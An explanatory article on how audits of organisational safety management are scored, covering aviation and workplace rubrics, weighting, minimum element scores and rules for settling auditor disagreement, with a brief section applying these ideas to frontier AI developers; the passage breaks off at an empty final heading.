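# Graded audits of organisational safety management: scoring, disagreement, gaming and legal force

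## What does a safety management audit examine?

A safety management audit is a structured examination of how an organisation finds hazards, controls them and learns from its failures. Auditors read manuals, talk to staff, check samples of records and report where the organisation's safety management falls short. Many also grade each part of it. Factories, airlines and chemical plants have been audited this way for decades, and researchers now want something similar for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence.

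A safety management audit examines the safety management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which an organisation identifies hazards, controls them, checks the controls and learns from failures. In *Occupational Health and Safety Management Audit Instruments*, a literature review for the Institute for Work & Health in Toronto, Bigelow and Robson (2005) reserve the word "audit" for an assessment of this whole system. Other writers use it more loosely. A 1995 list by Glendon, which Bigelow and Robson cite, has six kinds of safety audit, including technical audits of a plant, checks of compliance with the law and audits of a single topic such as hazardous substances. If a technical audit found a corroded valve, auditors of the management system would want to know why nobody inside the company had found it first.

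### Four components and one hazard

The most widely used description of a safety management system comes from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, divides the system into four components. Safety policy sets out senior management's commitments and who is accountable for what. Safety risk management involves finding hazards and deciding how to control them. Safety assurance involves checking that the controls work in daily use, and safety promotion covers training and communication. In the United States, organisations under *14 CFR Part 5*, the federal regulation on safety management systems, must have all four components, suited to their size and complexity. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) extends the requirement to certified heliports and certified operators of international drone flights from 26 November 2026.

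Suppose a baggage handler accidentally makes a small dent in an aircraft with a belt loader, the vehicle that carries bags up to the hold. Even a small dent can weaken a pressurised fuselage. Whether anyone hears of it depends first on policy. If management has promised not to punish honest reports, and the handler believes the promise, he reports the dent.

The next stage is risk management. *Safety Management System*, a guide from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), divides it into five steps: describe the system, identify the hazard, analyse the risk, assess it and control it. For the belt loader, analysts would describe how vehicles approach a parked aircraft, name the hazard (fuselage damage that nobody notices before take-off), estimate its likelihood and severity, and decide whether the airline can accept the risk. If it cannot, they would choose a control, such as requiring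 a second person to guide the driver over the last few metres.

Assurance starts once the rule is in force. Supervisors watch aircraft being loaded, and engineers count new dents. If crews skip the guide whenever a flight is late, the FAA calls this a nonconformance, and it leads to corrective action, such as more staff at busy hours. If crews follow the rule and new dents keep appearing, the control is at fault, and the hazard goes back to risk management for a fresh analysis. Promotion happens at the same time. New handlers learn the rule, and the man who filed the report hears the outcome, which makes him more likely to file another.

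Some hazards never enter the loop. *Evaluating Safety Management Effectiveness* (Hollinger, Baker and Morell, 2021) gives the example of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where an explosion in April 2010 killed eleven crew members and released nearly five million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The companies had risk management processes, but they changed the well's design and procedures late, and they seem to have made key decisions ad hoc, without formal risk analysis or review by their own experts. Management measured and rewarded personal safety and gave too little attention to the risk of losing control of the well.

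Auditors cannot grade a component such as "risk management" as a whole, so they divide it into elements and assess each one separately. ICAO's framework has twelve elements, including hazard identification, management of change (the element that failed on Deepwater Horizon), emergency planning and training. The *Safety Management System (SMS) Evaluation Tool* (2019) from SM ICG, a collaboration group of 18 aviation authorities, uses the same twelve and adds a section on dealings with outside organisations. Each element has more specific indicators. Hazard identification has seven, including whether staff say they trust the reporting policy.

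### Product, written policy and practice

People who call a company safe may mean its product, its written policy, or what its staff do from day to day. A company can easily do well on one of these and badly on another. An airline can have sound aircraft but careless procedures, or an excellent manual that few employees have read.

SM ICG's ratings distinguish what an organisation documents from what it does in practice. An indicator is "Present" if the organisation's documents describe it and "Suitable" if it fits the organisation's size, work and risks. It is "Operating" if people use it and it produces an output, and "Effective" if it achieves the desired outcome. For a confidential reporting system, Present means that the manual describes the system, with deadlines and a way to reply to reporters. Operating means that staff file reports and get replies. Effective requires a healthy number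 of good reports, staff who trust the process and managers who use the reports to make better decisions. An evaluator can usually judge whether something is Present from documents alone, but may need records and face-to-face conversations to judge whether it is Operating.

The group also requires a item to be Present before it can count as Operating, reasoning that documentation makes outcomes consistent and repeatable. A small firm with good habits but a thin manual will therefore get a lower rating than its practice merits.

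Hollinger and colleagues distinguish more sharply between audits and evaluations. They treat an audit as a snapshot of which minimum criteria an organisation meets, and argue that only a separate, more subjective evaluation can establish whether the system reduces risk. MITRE, which published their paper, offers such evaluations, so it has an interest in the argument. The distinction between compliance and effect still holds, but SM ICG's ratings show that one examination can cover both if the auditors gather the right evidence.

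The same distinction is easy to miss with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Their product is the model, and they test it a great deal. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also published frontier safety frameworks, policies for assessing and controlling severe risks from their most capable models. An outsider cannot learn from the test results or the framework what staff do when a test goes badly. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats the two subjects separately. It describes evaluations of model capabilities as almost universal, though very uneven in rigour. It also notes that a company that discovers worrying behaviour in its system might escalate the problem quickly or play it down to pursue other priorities,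 and that the risk depends largely on which it does. Organisational audits "are not common in the AI ecosystem", though this is the contributors' judgement and not a count. The Consensus adds that some companies have revised their frameworks after crossing earlier risk thresholds or when regulations took effect. An auditor would therefore have to establish which version was in force on the day of a given decision.

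### What auditors do, and for whom

An audit begins with its scope, which is the sites, elements and period it will cover and the criteria it will apply. Scope can determine the result in advance, since auditors who visit only a company's best plant will describe only that plant. When one organisation holds several aviation certificates under a single safety management system, SM ICG wants a single evaluation of the whole. If separate inspection teams are unavoidable, they should share their results and give the organisation one message.

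Auditors then read the documents and test them against other evidence. SM ICG has evaluators interview the senior executive accountable for safety, to check that person's understanding of the safety policy, and then interview staff to see how well they know it. Evaluators also look at how many reports staff file, whether people report their own mistakes and how quickly the organisation closes each report. One of the more useful prompts is to trace a single hazard from the register. For the belt loader, an auditor would look for the original report, the risk assessment, the name of the manager who accepted the risk, and evidence that someone later checked whether guides were actually guiding the loader. This takes little time and shows the handovers between departments, which reading each department's manual would miss.

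Auditors examine only a sample of this evidence, usually a small one. Bigelow and Robson describe an audit of an ammonia storage facility in which two auditors read company documents, interviewed 22 people and scored 51 topics. In a Dutch study of maintenance at eight chemical companies, which they also review, each audit took one to three days and the reports averaged 12 pages. Auditors use a few days of evidence to judge a year or more of work, so it matters who picks the interviewees and files, because an organisation that picks them can show the auditors only what it wants them to see.

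After the written report, the organisation has to work out why each failure happened and correct it, and the auditors (or their successors) have to check that the correction worked. SM ICG tells evaluators to look for repeat findings and overdue actions. A finding that recurs year after year suggests that the organisation fixed each instance but not the cause.

Audits differ in who carries them out. In an internal audit, the auditors belong to a unit of the organisation that is independent of the work it assesses and reports to the board. In a customer audit, a buyer examines its supplier, as when an airline checks the contractor that maintains its engines. In a third-party audit, the auditors come from a body independent of the organisation, such as a certification firm or a regulator. Bigelow and Robson note that internal auditors often know the system in more detail but may have more conflicts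 of interest. Outside auditors can also have conflicts, as when a consultant stands to win further work depending on what the audit finds.

### Findings and scores

An audit does not have to produce a score. Its basic output is the nonconformity, a finding that the organisation has not met a stated requirement. Auditors judge each requirement as either met or not met, whereas an element score rates a whole element on a scale from poor to excellent.

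Suppose auditors at a refinery sample 20 recent equipment changes and find that two went ahead without a risk assessment, which is a nonconformity. The score for management of change also depends on the quality of the other 18 assessments. Engineers may have done them carefully and considered how several small changes might combine, or they may have copied the same form each time. Two refineries with the same nonconformity could therefore deserve very different scores.

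Under SM ICG's rules, once a safety management system is up and running, an inspector should issue a finding if a process is not Operating. If the process operates but does no good, the inspector may offer only an "observation", which is a suggestion for improvement. Inspectors therefore issue findings against organisations that fail to do something, but largely not against those that do it badly. Scores can record this difference, but they are less useful on the shop floor because a score of "six out of ten" doesn't show a refinery what to fix, as a nonconformity does.

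### What organisations use scores for

SM ICG recommends against scoring safety management systems. Organisations and regulators still want scores, because they can compare them and attach consequences to them. How accurate the scores must be depends on how they are used.

A first diagnosis needs the least. Bigelow and Robson conclude that low inter-rater reliability (the degree to which different auditors give the same score to the same evidence) is not a large concern when an organisation only wants a baseline. A rough score will still point to the weakest elements. For the more demanding uses it helps to write a score as a sum:

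$$S = T + g + a + e$$

Here $T$ is the element's true quality, $g$ is any leniency shared by all auditors who use the method, $a$ is the particular auditor's habitual leniency, and $e$ is the chance error of one visit. Strictness counts as negative leniency.

Tracking a site's progress means subtracting its old score from its new one. If the same auditor returns, $g$ and $a$ cancel and the only error left is chance. *Developing a global occupational health and safety management system model for Japanese companies* describes a site that appointed a safety officer in its manufacturing department, drew up a list of hazards and changed its health checks. At a second audit in August 2016, eight items had risen by two points or more. This is evidence of improvement if repeat audits of an unchanged site would differ by less than two points. If the auditor changes between visits, the evidence is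 weaker because $a$ no longer cancels. Bigelow and Robson warn that poor agreement between successive auditors could give a false picture of progress, especially because audits are infrequent.

Different sites usually have different auditors, which can distort comparisons between them. Suppose one plant has a true quality of 6 and its auditor scores one point too high, while another has a true quality of 6.5 and its auditor scores half a point too low. The plants score 7 and 6, so the worse plant ranks first. Comparing scores cancels out only the leniency that all auditors share.

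Tying rewards to scores places a further demand on the scale, because the size of the gaps between scores then matters as well as their order. Hollinger and colleagues list lower insurance premiums among the benefits that organisations with effective programmes report. An insurer who gave the same discount for every extra point would need each point to correspond to about the same reduction in expected losses, whether the site moved from five to six or from eight to nine. Financial rewards also give the organisation a reason to raise its score whether or not safety improves, and SM ICG warns that scoring may encourage behaviour that undermines a good safety culture.

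Certification needs the most accurate scores, because the certifier compares one score with a fixed pass mark and no error cancels. If every auditor scores one point too high, the ranking of sites and each site's measured progress are still correct, but a site whose true quality is 6 receives a certificate when the pass mark is 7. Bigelow and Robson worry that unreliable audits lead certifiers to grant or withhold accreditation wrongly. SM ICG, whose members include the regulators that certify airlines, says that authorities should not use scores as a pass/fail criterion. For initial approval, it has them check instead that every process is Present and Suitable.

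## How does evidence become an element score?

Auditors reach a score in stages, and some information is lost at each one. They start with a criterion, such as "the organisation assesses the risks of a change before making it", and gather evidence on whether the organisation meets it. They then turn the evidence into a grade or a number of points using a rubric, a written set of criteria that describes what earns each grade. Finally, they combine the grades or points within each element into an element score, and the element scores into a total.

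Suppose an airline assessed the risks of only 18 of 20 recent changes. Auditors who score by counting the changes assessed would award 18 points out of 20, while auditors who require every change to be assessed would give a lower grade.

Real procedures differ in much the same way. Transport Canada's *Safety Management System Assessment Guide* (2005) has a five-point scale for airlines and other aviation companies. SM ICG sorts each indicator into one of its four levels. Auditors for Canada's Certificate of Recognition (COR), a workplace safety certificate, mostly add up points.

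### Transport Canada's anchors

Transport Canada's scheme has six components and 17 elements. Assessors review the company's documents two months before they visit. After the visit the team members compare notes, agree on their observations and match these against the anchors for each element. An anchor is the description that goes with one grade. Scores run from 1 to 5 in steps of at least half a point. The anchors for risk management are, in slightly shortened form:

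| Score | Anchor for risk management |
|---|---|
| 1 | The organisation has no process for evaluating and managing risks |
| 2 | Grade 3 "less some aspects" |
| 3 | It assesses the severity, exposure and probability of each risk; has criteria for tolerable risk; has strategies for controlling risk; evaluates whether corrective measures work; and documents its actions, with timelines |
| 4 | All of grade 3 and some aspects of grade 5 |
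| 5 | All of grade 3, and it classifies risks, shares best-practice guidelines with the industry, builds the results into its own procedures, and can demonstrate the process through records |

Only grades 1, 3 and 5 have descriptions of their own. This saves a lot of drafting but leaves the grades in between vague. A company that lacks one of the five conditions for a 3 and a company that lacks four both belong somewhere between 1 and 3, and the assessors have to decide where. A company given a 2.5 gets a 90-day notice to correct the problem, while a company given a 2 gets 30 days.

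Grade 3 is the legal minimum under the Canadian Aviation Regulations, and a company must meet all of its conditions to get it. An airline that met four of the five conditions for a 3 and all four extra conditions for a 5 would score no more than 2.5. If the nine conditions earned equal points, the same airline would get 8 out of 9, or 89%. Requiring every condition makes sense when the grade marks a legal minimum, since an airline can't make up for breaking one rule by doing more than another requires.

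The minimum is much harder to reach in some elements than in others. Grade 3 for quality assurance has eleven conditions, including an independent audit function and a procedure for recording whether corrective action worked. Grade 3 for the non-punitive reporting policy has one condition, that a policy exists giving immunity to employees who report problems. Whether staff trust the policy and whether the company applies it count only towards a 5, so an airline can reach the minimum without either. It is also unclear what "less some aspects" could mean when there is only one aspect.

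Some conditions appear at two grades, so they cannot help an assessor tell those grades apart. In the element on reporting, for example, corrective action in response to an analysed event is a condition for a 3 and, in almost the same words, one of the additional conditions for a 5. Transport Canada tells assessors to treat the criteria as guidelines and lets them give credit for good features that are not listed.

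### SM ICG's four levels

Transport Canada's higher grades mostly add tasks for the company, whereas SM ICG's higher levels mostly concern how well the company does the same task. For management of change, SM ICG's Present level means the organisation has a process for identifying whether a change affects safety. Suitable means it has also defined the triggers, responsibilities and deadlines for that process, and that the process covers business changes such as a reorganisation. To be Operating, the organisation must use the process and put risk controls in place before deciding to go ahead. To be Effective, it must use the process for all changes that may affect safety, consider their cumulative effect, and follow up to check that each was implemented safely.

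The airline that assessed 18 changes out of 20 would probably be rated Operating. It could be rated Effective only if the two missed changes were irrelevant to safety. Under Transport Canada's 2005 anchors, the two omissions might not have lowered its score, because those anchors require formal hazard analysis of new aircraft and major reorganisations only for a 5 on proactive hazard reporting.

SM ICG's evaluators record a level for each indicator and then write a short summary. They do not have to calculate a total. The group's sample summary is a grid with a row for each component and columns that run from "Initiating" to "Excellence", so a reader can see at once, for example, that an organisation is strong on training and weak on risk management. Australia's aviation regulator adopted the tool with the same four levels and rules for issuing findings, but CASA (2024) omits SM ICG's section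 on scoring.

An AI developer could use the four levels almost as they are. Defining what counts as a change would be harder. A new model clearly counts, but giving an existing model a new tool or loosening the filter on its answers might too. If the rubric doesn't define "change", the developer can decide for itself which changes need a risk assessment.

### Points in a COR audit

COR started in Alberta in 1989, and several provinces now use it. In British Columbia, go2HR runs the scheme for tourism and hospitality employers. Its *Large Employer Audit Tool* (2017) has eight elements and 1,080 available points. Auditors score documents, interviews and observations of people at work separately.

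Some questions are all-or-nothing, such as one that awards 10 points if the employer has a joint health and safety committee. Others have a range of points. In an example from go2HR's *Completing the Audit Tool*, a committee has discussed four of the last five accident investigations, so the auditor awards four-fifths of 20 points, or 16. Another example asks whether qualified people help identify hazards. The auditor reads 34 risk assessments and finds that none names the people who wrote it, which earns 0 out of 5 for documents. But 29 of 35 employees describe the process well in interviews, which earns 5 out of 5. The total for the question is 5 out of 10.

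Those 29 employees are 83% of the total, but their answers earn the employer full marks because, for most interview questions, the auditor awards all the points once more than 70% of the answers are positive. This allows for the odd nervous or forgetful employee, but it also makes the score jump just above 70%. For example, one question, worth 40 points, is whether supervisors check that workers are competent. The employer gets 28 points if seven supervisors out of ten give a positive answer, and all 40 if eight do.

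Counting can also hide how serious a lapse is. Under go2HR's *COR Policies and Procedures Manual* (2024), auditors score observations by number, not severity, and round every score to the nearest whole number. Suppose an auditor watches 54 tasks for a question worth 10 points and sees 53 done properly. In the other, a kitchen worker reaches into a running machine. The score is 53/54 of 10, or 9.8, which rounds to 10. The auditor must still list the lapse in the notes but doesn't have to recommend a correction, because the manual requires one only when a question scores less than full points.

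The scheme has some good safeguards. A reviewer at go2HR checks every score against the auditor's notes and comments if the only justification is "yes". The scores for some questions also depend on the answers to others. If an employer has completed only half of its hazard assessments, it can get at most half of the 40 points for written safety procedures, however good those procedures are. This prevents an employer from earning full marks for procedures without working out which hazards they should cover.

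COR's method leaves an auditor less to decide than the phrase "less some aspects" does, but much of the judgement has moved to the people who wrote the questions. They decided, for example, that supervisors' checks on competence should be worth 40 points and that seeing workers follow safe procedures should be worth 10.

### Grades are ordered categories

The grades form an ordinal scale, which means they record only order. Operating is better than Suitable, and Effective is better than Operating, but the definitions don't specify how much better. With lengths, by contrast, the gap between two and three metres is the same as the gap between three and four.

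The difference matters when anyone adds grades together. Suppose one airline is Operating on two indicators, while another is Suitable on the first and Effective on the second. If the four levels are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, both airlines score 6. SM ICG advises any regulator that insists on scoring to use weighted or even exponential points, so that organisations have a reason to aim for Effective. With 1, 2, 4 and 8 points, the second airline scores higher, by 10 to 8. With 1, 5, 8 and 9 points, the first scores higher, by 16 to 14. All three sets of points keep the levels in order, so the evidence alone doesn't determine which airline is better, and their ranking depends on the points chosen.

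Even the number assigned to the lowest grade can affect whether a company passes. If a company gets the second-highest of five grades on each of six elements, its score depends on how the grades are numbered. On a scale from 0 to 4, it scores 18 out of 24, or 75%. On a scale from 1 to 5, which Transport Canada uses, it scores 24 out of 30, or 80%. With a pass mark of 80%, the company would pass only on the second scale, even with the same audit findings.

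An auditor can say that an element has moved up a grade since last year, or that every element has reached at least the third grade, without knowing how far apart the grades are. COR's points look more like real measurements, and some of them start as measurements, such as the share of supervisors who gave a good answer. But adding that share to points for having a written policy requires someone to decide how many good answers a policy is worth.

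### Weights and inapplicable elements

A total is usually a weighted average. If element $i$ has score $s_i$, maximum score $m_i$ and weight $w_i$, then

$$\text{Total} = 100\% \times \frac{\sum_{i \in A} w_i \,(s_i/m_i)}{\sum_{i \in A} w_i}$$

where $A$ is the set of elements that apply to the organisation. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the total between 0 and 100% when some elements drop out.

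The weights should reflect what the designers think matters. In go2HR's tool, five elements, including leadership and hazard control, carry 15% each. Incident investigation and programme administration carry 10% each, and the joint committee carries 5%. The points don't follow these weights: workplace inspections have 105 points and a weight of 15%, while the joint committee has 110 points and a weight of 5%. A point for inspections therefore adds about three times as much to the total as a point for the committee. An employer who looks only at the points could easily miss this.

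Transport Canada's assessors average the elements within each component and then average the six components, so an element's weight depends on how many others share its component. Training is the only element in its component, so it makes up a sixth of the overall score. Safety policy is one of seven elements in its component, so it makes up one forty-second. Training therefore counts seven times as much as safety policy, which may only be a side effect of how the department grouped the elements.

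The British Safety Council's *Five Star Process Safety Management Audit Specification* (2025), written for sites where a fire, explosion or toxic release could cause a disaster, divides 5,000 points among 35 elements in four sections. The section on monitoring performance, which includes incident investigation and internal audits, has 276 points, or 5.5% of the total. The rules would allow a company to score nothing in that section and still get 94.5%, which is in the top band, "Excellent". In practice, a company that never investigated an incident would almost certainly lose points elsewhere too. Its report would still show the problem, because auditors mark any element below 60% in red as a high priority.

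Some elements don't apply to every organisation, such as contractor management in a company that has no contractors. The British Safety Council excludes these elements and adjusts the scoring, which means removing their points from both the organisation's score and the maximum possible score. This is fairer than giving a zero, which would penalise the company for lacking a hazard, or full marks, which would credit it for work it didn't do. But it makes every remaining element count for more. When Transport Canada published its guide, the regulations did not yet require airlines to have operational quality assurance, so assessors left that component out of the score. That left five components, and training rose from a sixth of the total to a fifth.

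It therefore matters who decides that an element doesn't apply. Transport Canada followed the regulations. Auditors using the 2017 COR tool strike out any question that doesn't apply. Under the 2024 manual, go2HR allows this only where the guideline for that question specifically permits it.

### What a total of 87.5% can hide

In this example, auditors have graded three companies from 0 to 4 on six equally weighted elements, and the companies pass or fail under the COR rule. The Government of Alberta's *Get a Certificate of Recognition (COR)* sets the pass mark at 80% overall and 50% in each element, and go2HR uses the same figures. The 50% mark is a floor, meaning a minimum that every element must reach whatever the total.

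| Element | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Hazard identification | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Management of change | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Incident learning | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Internal assurance | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Competence | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Total out of 24 | 21 (87.5%) | 21 (87.5%) | 18 (75%) |
| Lowest element | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Result | Fails on the floor | Passes | Fails on the total |

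Companies A and B have the same total, but Company A has one serious weakness that the total doesn't show. Its managers lead well, its staff spot hazards and it learns from accidents, yet it changes its plant or procedures with little idea of what might go wrong. Its good work elsewhere may not protect it, because after a change its hazard register still describes the old plant. The Deepwater Horizon explosion followed late changes to the well that were made without formal risk analysis.

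Averaging lets a strength in one element offset a weakness in another. This is reasonable for some pairs of elements, since a company with slightly weak training may get by if its supervisors are very good. It is less reasonable when one element protects against something that no other element would catch. An average can't show where a company is weak, but it is still informative. Researchers at the University of British Columbia found that Alberta firms with lower overall COR scores had higher injury rates.

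Without a minimum score for each element, an 80% pass mark would let a company score zero on any element worth 20% of the total or less and still pass. Every element in go2HR's audit falls within that limit. An employer with full marks elsewhere could score zero for hazard identification and control and pass with 85%. It could also score zero for its joint committee and pass with exactly 80%.

Giving management of change extra weight would not solve this. It would need nearly twice the weight of each other element before Company A's total fell below 80%. Suppose it has exactly twice the weight, and a fourth company scores 1 for incident learning and 4 for everything else. That company's total is 89%, higher than it would be with equal weights. Raising one element's weight lowers the share of all the others, so weights can't guard against a very low score in whichever element it occurs, whereas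 a floor can.

A company could avoid the floor by persuading its auditors that the weak element doesn't apply. If they excluded management of change, Company A's total would rise from 87.5% to 100% (20 out of 20), and it would pass without having improved anything.

### What a floor costs

A minimum score catches weaknesses only at the level where it applies. In go2HR's audit, the element on hazard control has 125 points, of which 10 depend on whether the auditor sees employees wearing protective equipment. If nobody wore any but everything else earned full points, the element would still score 92%. The rule is stricter in Ontario. IHSA, which grants the certificate there, requires at least 65% in each element, and its *COR 2020 Transition Tool* (2020) adds the same minimum for each sub-element.

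IHSA calls its 65% minimum for each element the national standard, although Alberta and British Columbia certify employers at 50%. So the same weak element can keep an employer from being certified in one province but not in another, which suggests that the minimum is more a policy choice than a known boundary between safe and unsafe. The required overall mark varies too. In Alberta's construction industry, ACSA's *COR™ Process* sets 60% for the yearly internal audits that keep a certificate valid between full audits.

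A floor also makes the result depend on the auditors' least favourable judgement. Suppose a company deserves to clear the floor in every element, but only narrowly, and the auditors have a 5% chance of wrongly putting any one element below it. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one element wrongly fails is

$$1 - 0.95^{6} \approx 26\%$$

for six elements, and 58% for the 17 in Transport Canada's scheme. In a total, an element that the auditors mark too harshly can offset one that they mark too kindly. Under a floor it can't. Dividing a safety management system into more elements gives a more detailed diagnosis, but it also gives a borderline company more chances to fail by mistake.

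Floors also apply regardless of an element's weight. The joint committee is worth only 5% of go2HR's total, yet an employer that scores 49% for it fails, as does one that scores 49% for hazard control. If the designers think the committee matters a third as much as hazard control, it is odd to let it block a certificate on its own. A high floor can also lead a company to spend money on its lowest-scoring element even if its greatest danger lies elsewhere. One remedy is to apply floors only to elements whose failure the rest of the system couldn't compensate for. In most dangerous industries, these would include management of change.

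Another option is to soften the consequences of scoring below the floor. Transport Canada gives a company that scores under 3 either 30 or 90 days to propose a correction, then decides whether to accept it or suspend the company's certificate. A company that was graded wrongly then loses some weeks to extra work and an argument with the assessor, while one that was graded correctly has a deadline for fixing the problem. To pass under COR's rule, Company A would only have to raise its management of change grade from 1 to 2, which would add just four percentage points to its total.

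## What happens when auditors disagree or evidence falls between two grades?

The grade on a single element can decide whether a company gets a certificate, so auditors need a way to settle doubtful grades. A grade may be in doubt because auditors interpret the same evidence differently or because the evidence falls between two grades.

Auditors can weigh the same evidence differently. Suppose two auditors at a chemical plant read the same 40 hazard reports. One gives hazard identification a 4 because staff file so many. The other gives it a 3 because 37 of the reports concern slips, trips and loose handrails, and hardly any concern leaks.

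Under the plant's rubric, management of change scores a 2 if there is a written procedure for assessing changes and every department follows it. The plant has the procedure, but only two out of three departments follow it. Even an auditor working alone would find this hard to grade, because the plant does more than a 1 requires but less than a 2.

Discussion may well settle the grade for hazard identification, because the auditor who gave a 4 may not have noticed what was missing from the reports. It is less useful for management of change, because both auditors already know what the three departments do and need a rule for grading a company that meets part of an anchor. To find out which problem they have, the auditors can each list which of the anchor's conditions the company meets. If the lists match and the grades still differ, the rubric probably needs a clearer rule.

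### When the evidence falls between two grades

The strictest rule comes from the European Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material* (2013). It covers the organisations that run air traffic control, which grade themselves on five levels from A to E before a national authority checks their answers. An organisation may choose a level only if it meets everything described there. If it meets parts of several adjacent levels, it must choose the lower one, so under this rule the chemical plant would get a 1.

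Any error under this rule is likely to make the score too low. An organisation that meets all but one of the conditions for level D gets the same C as one that meets none, so years of progress can go unrecorded. The rule also encourages arguments about wording, because a whole grade may depend on whether one condition counts as met.

EASA's guidance is inconsistent on this. *Verification of ANSP EoSM by NSA/competent authority*, an appendix for the authorities that check the answers, tells organisations to choose the level that "best describes" them. On a natural reading, an organisation that has everything required for C and nearly everything required for D could choose D. The stricter wording probably prevails, because the appendix is only guidance, but a manager who read only the appendix could overrate the organisation in good faith.

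EASA also requires a score to be lowered if an inspection shows that it is too high, but inspectors' findings are not meant to raise a score that is too low. This makes sense if organisations that grade themselves mostly err upwards. However, it also gives them a reason to overrate themselves, because at worst their score drops to the correct level, whereas an organisation that underrates itself keeps the low score until it next fills in the questionnaire.

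Transport Canada's half points preserve more information. But its guide describes 1.5, 2 and 2.5 the same way, as "partially implemented but not effective", and leaves assessors to choose among them. An assessor who wants to avoid a quarrel can award 2.5 where 2 would be fairer, which gives the company the longer deadline for proposing a correction.

*The Risk Management Maturity Model* (RM3, 2019), from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), has 26 criteria and five levels: ad-hoc, managed, standardised, predictable and excellence. When the evidence on one criterion spans several levels, assessors consider its consistency, quantity, quality and age, then choose the level that occurs most often (the mode). ORR warns them against generalising too quickly, for example from poor document control at one small depot to thirty much larger ones.

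The mode can be lower than the grade most of the evidence supports. If four pieces of evidence point to managed, three to standardised and three to predictable, the mode is managed, while the median, or middle value, is standardised. The mode can also hide a rare but serious failure, since a railway that handles nine changes well and one disastrously would get the grade for the nine. And a company might be able to shift the mode by submitting many similar documents, unless the assessors count them as one piece of evidence.

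ORR's example of a completed safety culture form, for a company called Fenrail, has six criteria at predictable, ten at standardised, seven at managed and one at ad-hoc. Fenrail's culture therefore rates as standardised, the most common level. If two of those ten criteria had been at managed instead, Fenrail's rating would have dropped a level. INSA's *MLMA Tool Guide*, written for a health-care maturity model in Portugal, points out that levels can also tie for most common. RM3's instructions on collating evidence have no rule for ties.

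### Rules for settling a disagreement

When auditors disagree, they can first try consensus scoring, discussing the evidence until they agree on one score. If they still disagree, they need a tie-breaking rule. Every such rule makes some errors more likely than others, and people can abuse any of them.

| Rule | Error it favours | How people can abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss until everyone agrees | The mistakes of the most senior or confident auditor | A stubborn auditor holds out until the others give in |
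| Take the mean | The mistakes of whoever gave the most extreme score | An auditor exaggerates to move the average |
| Take the median | Ignoring one auditor who saw something serious | Whoever picks a team of three chooses two lenient auditors |
| Take the higher score | Scores that are too high | The company wins over one auditor |
| Take the lower score | Scores that are too low | One hostile auditor fails the company |
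| Let the lead auditor decide | The lead auditor's habitual leniency or strictness | The company concentrates on persuading the lead |
| Gather more evidence | Neither, if the auditors fix the sample in advance | The company uses the delay to create missing records |
| Record both scores | Neither, but someone else has to decide | The company advertises the higher score |

The mean and the median are the same with two auditors, but with three the median is harder to manipulate. Suppose one auditor thinks a company deserves a 2 and expects both colleagues to give it a 3. An honest score produces a mean of 2.7, but the auditor can lower the mean to 2 by scoring 0. The median is 3 either way. Using the mean also assumes that the gaps between grades are equal, which the rubric doesn't establish.

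When auditors disagree about the facts, the best remedy is more evidence, but they should first agree on what to look for and how it would affect the grade. At the chemical plant, they might agree to check the last five leaks and give hazard identification a 4 only if staff had reported the danger beforehand in at least four. Otherwise, they may keep looking until they find support for whichever grade they already prefer. Transport Canada lets its assessors go back to interviews and records as new information emerges, although they must deliver their report within 30 days.

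### The same evidence can pass or fail

Suppose the two auditors grade all six elements from the earlier example. They agree on four and differ by one grade on the other two. To pass, the company needs 80% overall and 50% in every element.

| Element | Auditors' scores | Higher score | Mean | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Hazard identification | 3 and 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
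| Management of change | 1 and 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Incident learning | 3 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Internal assurance | 3 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Competence | 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total out of 24 | | 20 (83.3%) | 19 (79.2%) | 18 (75%) |
| Lowest element | | 50% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Result | | Passes | Fails on both | Fails on both |

The company passes only if both disagreements are resolved in its favour. If the auditors agreed after discussion on a 3 for hazard identification and a 2 for management of change, the company would meet the floor but fail on the total, with 79.2%.

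Taking the higher or lower score also adds a bias that grows with the number of auditors. Suppose the auditors are neither lenient nor strict on average, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The mean of two scores is then correct on average, and its standard deviation is only $\sigma/\sqrt{2}$, or about $0.71\sigma$. The lower of the two scores is too low by an average of

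$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56\,\sigma$$

and the higher is too high by the same amount. With four auditors, the lowest score is about $1.03\sigma$ too low on average. Under the lower-score rule, a company could therefore get a worse grade just because the regulator sent a bigger team. None of these rules corrects for leniency that all the auditors share.

### What the guides prescribe

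The guides offer much less help with disagreement than with mixed evidence. The scoring chapter of Transport Canada's guide has no rule for a team that can't agree, and the form has room for only one score per element. If one assessor gives a 2 and another a 3, the company meets the minimum if the team records the higher score, has 90 days to propose a correction if it records the mean, and has 30 days if it records the lower score.

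SM ICG acknowledges that inspectors' judgements may be subjective, and recommends evaluation by a team, training with case studies from real companies, and checks on how inspectors use the tool in practice. These measures should make disagreements rarer, but they don't resolve them. *Safety Oversight Following the Implementation of Safety Management Systems (SMS)* (2022), also from SM ICG, repeats the group's advice that separate inspection teams should give an organisation one message, but it has no rule for choosing that message if their ratings conflict.

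ORR's rule about the mode applies to pieces of evidence, and RM3's guidance on using the criteria doesn't cover disagreement between assessors. ORR's web page, *Risk Management Maturity Model (RM3)*, does list "reducing the risk of differing interpretation" among the regulator's aims, and it offers online training and assessment spreadsheets.

The gap matters least for ORR, which describes RM3 as a way to structure discussions and says it is not an audit or compliance tool. SM ICG rejects using scores as a pass mark, but its ratings still decide initial approval, so a disagreement over whether a process is Suitable could determine whether an organisation gets its certificate. The gap is also serious at Transport Canada, where a low score starts a process that can end with the company losing its certificate.

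### Scoring before discussion

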